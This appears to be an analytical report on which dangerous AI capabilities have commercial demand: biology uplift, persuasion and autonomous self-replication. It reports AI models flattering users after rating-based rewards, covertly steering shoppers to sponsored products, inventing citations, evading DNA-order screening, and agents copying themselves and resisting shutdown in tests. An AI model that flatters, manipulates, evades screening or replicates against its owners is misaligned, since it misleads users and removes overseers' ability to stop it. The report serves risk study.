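1. The model received the altered sequences and knew that they came from AAV shells, but it got no examples with known results.
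2. For each sequence, it estimated the probability that the shell would assemble correctly.
3. It submitted its estimates once, with no chance to revise them, for comparison with real measurements.

Anthropic varied what the model had to work with. In one version, it could use only its own reasoning. In another, it could also consult ESM-2, a protein language model, which learns patterns from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns them from text. In the last version, it had no ready-made protein model but could train its own.

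Anthropic reports that Mythos-class models beat the protein language models on reasoning alone, and that it "did not explicitly train" them for the task. A likely explanation is that a protein language model learns what natural proteins look like, while a general model also learns from research on how this particular shell fits together.

This is some of the best evidence of a by-product capability in biology. Anthropic's wording does not rule out training on other biology tasks, and its statement about hacking has the same gap. OpenAI's gains in programming had not carried over to biology, so the skill more likely came from training on a wide range of text combined with better reasoning.

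The skill means fewer failed experiments for a gene-therapy company. Suppose a laboratory can test 1,000 shells and one in five assembles, giving it 200 to work with. If a model's selection raised the share to three in five, the same budget would yield 600. There is a market for such shells. In 2026, Dyno Therapeutics launched two new ones, for delivering genes to the nervous system and to muscle, and opened its AI models to other developers (Dyno Therapeutics, 2026).

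Someone altering a dangerous virus would also need to know whether the altered version still assembles. Gene-therapy companies next want to design viral shells that reach a chosen tissue and escape the immune system, and these skills are more worrying. The same properties that improve a treatment could make a pathogen deadlier and harder to vaccinate against.

The result falls far short of designing a dangerous virus. According to Anthropic, assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting. A whole virus also depends on how its proteins interact, how it moves through cells and whether its genome stays intact. The comparison used public protein models, which may be weaker than those a company trains on its own measurements.

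A second test from Dyno suggests that specialization matters less than it might seem. Test-takers make predictions about unfamiliar RNA sequences and design new sequences that score highly, and Dyno has results from 57 human specialists. According to OpenAI, the best of ten attempts by its specialized model, GPT-Rosalind, ranked above the 95th percentile of the humans on prediction. According to Anthropic, the average attempt by Mythos 5, a general model, beat the 90th percentile. A best attempt should beat an average one, so these results don't give GPT-Rosalind a clear lead.

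### How much do the models help a beginner?

Test scores alone suggest that the models could help weapon makers a great deal. The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. The best model of the time outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Later models did better. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 0.56, about two and a half times the experts' average of 0.221. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio says the model set records on three of the group's four knowledge tests with OpenAI's biology filters switched off.

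Zhang and colleagues tested whether beginners could use this ability. They recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, who answered some questions with AI and others with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds each worked either with AI or with only the internet, usually on a single programming task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems.

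With AI, the beginners were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval: 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only the internet and 15 to 30 minutes per question. About 90% of participants said the models' safeguards caused them little difficulty.

Unlike the computer-based work above, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 beginners in a real laboratory over eight weeks. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other half had only the internet. All participants worked alone and without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless AAV as a substitute.

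Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and it succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

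The main result does not rule out that AI helps, because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. The interval does make a very large effect unlikely, at least for beginners using those models.

### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

Experts wrote the test questions, using the right technical terms and including all the relevant details. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

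Many participants also got less help from the models than they could have. Four in ten members of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often outscored the beginners using them. More practice or a better product could close part of that gap, although participants in the laboratory trial who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells.

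A chain of tasks is also limited by its hardest step. Help with growing cells makes little difference if almost every beginner fails at assembling DNA, and for that step the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. That weakness may not have lasted, because drug companies need the same help and their demand pushed development toward this step. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind the following April, it said the most notable improvement over GPT-5.4 was in designing DNA and enzymes for this kind of work.

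OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* cautions that computer tests of protein models are "often of limited value" because better scores may not mean more useful proteins. The same caution applies to estimates of danger based on computer tests.

The evidence on newer models points to more help, but it is weaker. Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using AI and asked each pair to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. With Mythos 5, two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, while the pairs took 16 hours. But if all six pairs had been equally good, non-specialist pairs would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. The time saved is also a guess, because no pair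 worked without AI.

Anthropic's external and internal reviewers also found that Mythos 5 made overly optimistic plans, invented citations and data, and underestimated how failures add up in a laboratory. Experts got more out of it than beginners, which suggests that it may give the most help to people who already have some training. In a test of whether it could design DNA orders that evade screening by DNA manufacturers, it got past at least one kind of check for 2 of 10 pathogens.

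By August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) had concluded that Fable 5, the same underlying model, could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon. Outsiders can do little to check this. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes the company's assessment of a later model for relying largely on subjective evidence and disclosing no independent review of the chemical and biological risks. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models and more participants would be slow and expensive, but we would learn much more from it than from another set of test scores.

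### Do most customers need the dangerous part?

Biology may be the area where commercial value and danger are easiest to separate. A software company needs to find flaws in its own code, but a law firm, a bank or a programmer almost never needs knowledge of pathogens. Even in medicine, most work concerns human proteins, patient records and clinical trials. Of the 16 targets that Anthropic chose for its protein experiment, only one, a surface protein of Nipah virus, came from a pathogen that kills a large share of the people it infects, and a binder for that protein would be a first step toward a treatment. The targets are mostly standard test proteins, so they are only a rough guide to what drug companies want.

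The case against this view is that the exceptions are medically important. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Gene therapy needs altered viruses, and every drug developer needs to predict toxicity.

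Anthropic's experience supports both sides. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, which it could do because most of its customers wanted the model for other work. In August it opened the model to everyday health and educational questions, but kept virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked. The company acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology and drug development. It could set biologists' requests apart from everyone else's, but had not found a workable way to tell whether a biologist was making a vaccine or a weapon.

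As an invented example, suppose biology brings in 3% of an AI company's revenue, and a tenth of that comes from work with pathogens, altered viruses or toxins. If the company could block only that work, it would lose 0.3% of its revenue. If it couldn't separate that work from the rest and had to block all professional biology to be safe, it would lose 3%. Either loss is small for a company that earns most of its revenue from programming, but a full block would take away all the revenue of a company that sells only to drug developers.

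Fear probably makes AI companies more willing to accept such losses here than elsewhere. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost every AI leader asked in private names an engineered pathogen as the greatest worry. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis were among the signers of a 2026 open letter calling for more safeguards against AI-derived bioweapons.

Vetting should also be easier than in cybersecurity, because far fewer organizations work with dangerous pathogens than write software. It works best against lone attackers and small groups, who would struggle to pass as a vaccine laboratory. A government could pass as one much more easily. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs, and warns that sophisticated users know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

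## Who profits from AI that is good at changing people's minds?

Nearly every business wants to change people's minds, whereas few lawful customers want help spreading a pathogen. An AI model can persuade someone with accurate reasons, as an honest salesperson does by pointing out that a cheap printer uses expensive ink. It can also manipulate people through false claims, hidden motives or emotional weak points, which would work much less well if they understood what was happening. A product can also hold someone's attention without changing their opinions, by being pleasant enough that they keep coming back.

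A seller who depends on repeat business can often do well by giving customers accurate reasons to buy. Manipulation is more tempting when customers buy only once or cannot judge the product, as with a dubious supplement. A political campaign needs votes on a fixed date, so it loses little if a voter feels misled a month later. Fraudsters depend entirely on manipulation. Companion apps, which CNAS describes as offering an ongoing emotional and social relationship, earn money by holding users' attention, because users who lose interest stop paying.

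The same model can serve all these buyers, because working out what a person cares about and explaining a point clearly are useful in teaching, honest sales and fraud.

### How user ratings can teach flattery

A company can unintentionally train a model to manipulate people. If reinforcement learning rewards the model partly for high user ratings, and users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the model can learn to agree with them.

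Suppose a user asks about a flawed business plan. The table gives invented scores for two possible answers. The total combines a quality score with the share of users who would click "thumbs up".

| Answer | Quality | Thumbs up | Total if ratings count for 30% | Total if ratings count for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

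The model learns to point out the flaw in the plan if users' ratings count for 30%, and to praise the plan if they count for 60%. The increase seems like good customer service because the company is only giving its users' opinions more weight.

Something similar happened to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past chats, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

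OpenAI did not catch the model's flattery before release. The model did well on the company's standard tests, none of which measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. User approval had helped cause the flattery, so it was a poor way to detect the problem.

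OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The company also said it would test for flattery before launches and treat behavioral problems as a reason to block a launch. Measuring long-term satisfaction should help if users come to regret bad advice, but not if they never realize it was bad.

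Training a model to maximize the time people spend with it could have a similar effect, since people may talk longer to a chatbot that agrees with them. CNAS expects consumer products to aim for more users and engagement because these drive revenue. OpenAI says in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it does not optimize for time spent.

### What makes a model persuasive

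*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 19 models could change political opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 100. Most then discussed an issue with a model instructed to argue for one side, and everyone rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between those who had this conversation and a control group that did not.

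The average effect was 9.4 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a discussion than in a 200-word text. The table shows how much various changes added to the effect.

| Change | Points added to the effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
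| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, for open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, for leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o reveals the most about commercial development. As far as outsiders know, the versions were the same size and differed only in OpenAI's later training. The newer version was more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about that training to show whether persuasion was a goal or a by-product. The ratings signal in the withdrawn update cannot explain the change, because the newer version came out a month before that update. OpenAI may still have used ratings in other ways.

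One form of targeted training teaches a model to pick the most persuasive reply. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the scoring model chose the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use such methods to avoid the safeguards on commercial models. However, the scoring model was a version of GPT-4o, so the full system was larger than Llama 3.1 8B alone and still depended on an OpenAI model.

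The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the models were less accurate when they made more claims. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would move opinions by 15.9 points. Conversations of this kind averaged 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven per conversation, were inaccurate. Across all conditions, conversations averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

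When researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors therefore look more like a side effect of making so many claims than the reason people changed their minds. A company could sell a persuasive model that checks its facts, but a campaign or advertiser has little reason to pay for the checking unless it expects someone to catch the errors.

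The effects also faded. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a 10-point change would have shrunk to about 4 points. That is still a lasting change from a conversation that took nine minutes on average, but the participants were paid volunteers, and few voters would choose to spend that long arguing with a campaign's chatbot. If one adult in a hundred did, a 10-point effect on each would move average national opinion by only 0.1 points.

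An AI company doesn't have this difficulty, because about 1.2 billion people talk to ChatGPT every week. If the assistant's ordinary answers moved each user's opinion on some issue by one point, the total effect would be ten times the campaign's. The consumer market has given a few companies an audience no campaign could assemble, so how those companies train and instruct their own assistants matters more than what they sell to campaigns.

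### Steering shoppers toward sponsored products

The best evidence on what instructions can do in shopping comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of more than 5,000, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better than the others on average.

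The last column of the table shows the average detection score. A participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
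| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

In one experiment, replacing a search page with a chatbot did not significantly change the share of participants who chose a sponsored book, but telling the chatbot to persuade them more than doubled it. Labels and warnings lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could have been due to chance. The five models did not differ significantly, so ordinary assistants already have this skill, and a company only needs to instruct them to use it.

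The persuading chatbots rarely invented facts. They praised sponsored books warmly, but participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added warnings about the alternatives or described them flatly. A rule against false advertising would not cover this, because every sentence could be true.

Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. When participants in the persuasion groups learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first chosen to keep it. Most stood by their choice, perhaps because they liked the book or because one popular novel was about as good as another. People would probably be harder to steer if they were spending their own money on a car or a pension.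 But a real advertiser would promote products that suit the customer, which should make persuasion easier.

### Advertising and companionship as businesses

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, for adults in the United States on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go tier. As OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains, the company matches ads to the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. It imposed these limits:

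- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they appear separately with a label.
- Advertisers see totals such as views and clicks, but not conversations or personal details.
- During the test, ads would not appear near health, mental health or politics, or in accounts that OpenAI believed belonged to people under 18.

These limits rule out the kind of persuasion that worked best on the book buyers. Suppose an AI company earned $1 whenever someone chose a sponsored product. If a million shoppers behaved like the participants, the company would earn $268,000 if it only put sponsored products first and $612,000 if its chatbot also promoted them. Keeping answers independent would cost it more than half of the possible revenue. The $1 figure is made up and ChatGPT's ads work differently, but a company that keeps its promise to keep answers independent is probably giving up a lot of money.

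ChatGPT's advertising revenue has grown quickly. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported an annual rate of $1 billion. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The annual rate reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, though that peak may not last (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)).

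Even so, $2 billion a year is only about 5% of OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue. It comes to about $1.70 a year per weekly user, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. OpenAI therefore has a strong incentive to earn more from users who don't pay.

Advertisers also want evidence that the ads work. According to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026), some agencies complained in August that they were not seeing results. In Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*, one marketing consultant said that budgets "simply won't follow" if advertisers cannot demonstrate results. OpenAI can improve results by choosing ads better, without changing ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that works out what a user wants over several turns of conversation. The model is part of a system that also runs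 auctions between advertisers. If better matching stops producing gains, OpenAI will have to forgo more revenue to keep its promise of independent answers.

Meta and Google could profit from AI persuasion without selling it as a product. CNAS gives them as examples of companies that could use their own models to target advertising. This could be valuable even though Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization had only a small effect. They tested whether a model argues better when it knows about the person, whereas an advertiser can gain simply by showing an ad for a pram to someone who is expecting a baby.

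Companionship and erotica are another possible source of revenue. CNAS thinks erotica could become highly lucrative, as it did in home video and on the internet. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT but put it on hold indefinitely in March 2026. A large company that sells to banks and schools has more to lose from a scandal than a start-up that sells only companionship, so the riskiest products may come from small companies. The harm could be serious, and CNAS notes that courts are already hearing cases in which people talked intensively with chatbots before suicides and murders.

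### Does honesty pay better?

Revenue from customers who pay for AI directly is probably the strongest commercial force against manipulation. Businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue, and by August 2026 OpenAI's finance chief had told shareholders that its business revenue had overtaken its consumer revenue. A law firm that pays for legal research wants correct answers, since flattery could lose it a case. Personal subscribers have a similar interest. ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans carry no ads, so OpenAI gains nothing from steering those users toward an advertiser.

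Demand from enterprise customers discourages manipulation only when the paying customer is also the person receiving the advice. A retailer that buys a chatbot for its website is an enterprise customer too, and it may want the kind of persuasion that Salvi and colleagues tested. It would still want accurate answers about stock and delivery times, but it might be happy for the chatbot to describe rival products without enthusiasm. A growing enterprise market therefore does not guarantee less manipulation.

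Companies are also restrained by the fear of losing users' trust. In the book experiment, learning about the sponsorship made people who had used a chatbot value their choice less, but it hardly affected people who had used the search page. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. In March 2026 it reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, which suggests that a product can carry separate, labeled ads and still be trusted.

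But consumers' demand for safety is weak in general, and users cannot punish manipulation they don't notice. Only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias when the chatbot was persuading them, and 14.6% did when it had instructions to hide the persuasion. Participants in all the chatbot groups also rated the experience more highly than those who used search. Satisfaction surveys would therefore have given a company no reason to stop the manipulation, just as OpenAI's tests with users gave it no reason to hold back the GPT-4o update.

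### Persuasion in safety policies

An early version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework on April 15, 2025, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The company also stopped testing specifically for persuasion.

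OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. For persuasion, the company pointed instead to its rules against using its products to manipulate political views and to the safeguards that support those rules. This approach is defensible because a threshold suits a capability that could suddenly enable a catastrophe, while persuasion is more likely to do harm gradually, through many small effects.

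Mowshowitz objected strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a category for further research. Including it had been one of the original framework's advantages over other companies' frameworks. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. A ban on political manipulation is useful, but it doesn't show whether each new model is more persuasive than the last. The two versions of GPT-4o suggest that persuasiveness can change a good deal between ordinary updates.

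Keeping the category might not have prevented the flattery problem ten days later. A persuasion test measures whether a model can change someone's opinion when asked to, while the withdrawn update made GPT-4o too quick to endorse opinions that users already held. Detecting that problem requires testing how the model behaves in ordinary conversations.

Of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025, only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's listed persuasion. Google DeepMind's threshold for "harmful manipulation", as quoted by Winsome Marketing, covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, causing severe harm. Selling e-books would clearly fall outside this threshold. A chatbot that quietly steered millions of people toward one lender or insurer might too, because each customer's loss could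 be small and its operator might regard the steering as ordinary marketing.

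## Would anyone pay for AI that can copy itself and keep itself running?

Nearly every business has some use for persuasion, but very few want software they cannot switch off. *Autonomous replication* means an AI system obtains resources, copies itself to new machines and keeps itself running without human help. This requires five skills, some of which sell very well.

| Skill | What customers buy | Demand |
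|---|---|---|
| Working for a long time without supervision | Agents that finish whole programming or office projects | Very strong |
| Operating computers and cloud accounts | Agents that install software, run tests and manage servers | Strong |
| Earning or obtaining money | Agents that trade, do freelance jobs or shop within a budget | Small |
| Copying its own weights to another machine | Help with installing models on new servers when the customer asks | Almost none for an agent that copies itself unasked |
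| Surviving attempts to stop it | Services that restart after a crash | Almost none for an agent that resists its owner |

Copying a model and keeping it running are closer to ordinary work than they look. A company whose chatbot becomes more popular has to run more copies of the model, and someone has to install them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests whether an agent will copy itself while doing a job of this kind, balancing the load on a group of servers. Another test in the paper adds an automated process that keeps shutting services down to free up resources.

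Customers also pay for services that keep working when a server breaks, as long as the owner can still turn them off. This demand leads developers to make agents better at staying online, but discourages them from building agents that would use that skill against their owners.

### Measuring the part that sells

AI companies have a strong reason to train models for longer work, since heavy users of Claude Code cost their employers about 20 times as much as colleagues who don't use it. The usual measure of progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

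1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed.

The curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

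The chance of success is 50% when *t* equals *h*. If *b* is set to 1 for illustration, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a task of just under 7 hours and a 20% chance of completing one of 108 hours.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs, and a computer can check the answers. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project.

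By May 2026 METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports METR's results on new, harder tasks. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a 40-hour working week in two months and a 160-hour working month in about nine.

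The pace of improvement is more certain than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

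A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early progress was less impressive than it looks, but this does little to explain away the recent gains.

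A larger doubt is whether the horizons apply to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). METR's newer tests also required models to design new AI evaluations, which calls for judgment. METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

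An agent trying to replicate would have to do both kinds of work. Copying files and starting a server resemble METR's tasks, because the server either responds or it doesn't. Earning a steady income is much messier, since customers change their minds and websites close accounts. METR's trend is probably a better guide to how soon models will be able to copy themselves than to how soon they will earn enough to keep running.

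### Can current models copy themselves?

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills separately. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the five best models in the third quarter of that year did best at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money, which are also the stages nearest to paid work. They struggled with the later stages, copying themselves onto the new machines and keeping access to them.

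According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the average success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The chance of completing every stage of replication is much lower. A model with a 60% chance at each of the four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time, if the stages were independent. The tests also used simplified environments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's view that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

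Other reviews of that generation of models reached similarly cautious conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, found that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies and found only two on autonomous replication, with conflicting results. They rated the evidence "speculative", their lowest grade. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the models on sale now.

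*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes more recent experiments in which agents broke into test machines and copied themselves from one to the next. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens.

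Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. A model with only 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026.

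A replicator on such devices would be slow, with the number of copies doubling over days, but hard to shut down because there would be no central computer to turn off. Doubling every three days would turn one copy into about a thousand in a month, provided that nobody removed any and there were enough vulnerable devices. A simplified test can't show whether those conditions would hold. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous capabilities, since it would mean letting the system loose.

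AI companies now give replication less prominence than they once did. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, earlier versions of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed it as a capability that required safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities covers biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of a related danger, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

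### Agents with their own wallets

A few people want an agent that can support itself financially. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the path to full independence into four levels. At the first, an agent can do long tasks, but a person supplies its accounts and computing. At the second, it earns enough to cover its costs. At the third, it can set up copies of itself, so closing one account no longer stops it. At the fourth, it can also change its own strategy and code when conditions change. Nearly all the agents companies sell today are at the first level.

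An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue is at least as large as its operating costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(payment fees) + *C*(failed attempts)

The cost of failed work is easy to overlook. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes a hypothetical freelance agent that wins a $40 job building a web page. Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5, so $40 buys two million tokens, which must cover every unsuccessful bid and abandoned draft as well as the finished page.

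Earnings have been small so far. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that its maker says can run for about $1 an hour, or $168 a week. At that rate, the blogging agent would have made a $32 profit. That profit might not last, because an agent that publishes 2,000 posts a week may soon lose its readers or its account. In a 2025 test on complete freelance projects, a leading agent succeeded only 2.5% of the time. Today's agents are much better at long tasks, but Qu and colleagues note a lack of tests that measure both what an agent earns and what it spends.

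The best-known hobbyist project is the Automaton, an agent template that anyone can download. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, explains that it combines existing parts: a digital wallet, a way of making payments, and a regular check on how much money is left. The agent spends less when its balance runs low and stops when it reaches zero. A related service, Conway Cloud, is meant to let agents buy computing without a person opening an account or approving the purchase.

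The project's publicity goes well beyond this. Its creator, Sigil, calls the Automaton "self-improving, self-replicating" and says it needs no human operator, but warns users that some things may break. A wallet lets an agent spend money, which is far easier than earning it. Sigil also reports buying more servers for the service, so its growth depends on human money. Qu and colleagues conclude that there is still little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long periods.

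Larger businesses want something more limited. Splunk's *The Agent Economy* describes competing systems for small payments between machines, for purchases that a person has authorized, and for online shopping. It argues that once agents hold wallets, companies will need to monitor them in real time. Splunk sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point is sensible. A company that gives an agent a travel budget wants receipts and a spending limit, and doesn't want the agent to use leftover money to rent its own server.

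Self-copying agents could still attract investors. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each copy keeps enough money to run and sends part of any surplus to the developer. They expect agents that pay their developer to appear before fully independent ones. The person who launches such agents would collect the income, but if nobody could stop the agents, other people would bear most of the harm.

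Whether the copies spread depends on how fast they multiply and how fast people shut them down. Suppose each copy earns $200 a week, costs $168 to run and needs $100 to set up another. It can afford a new copy about every three weeks. If people shut each copy down after two weeks on average, it will produce about 0.6 new copies, and the copies will die out. If running costs halve, each copy will save $116 a week and produce about 2.3 new ones, so their number will grow.

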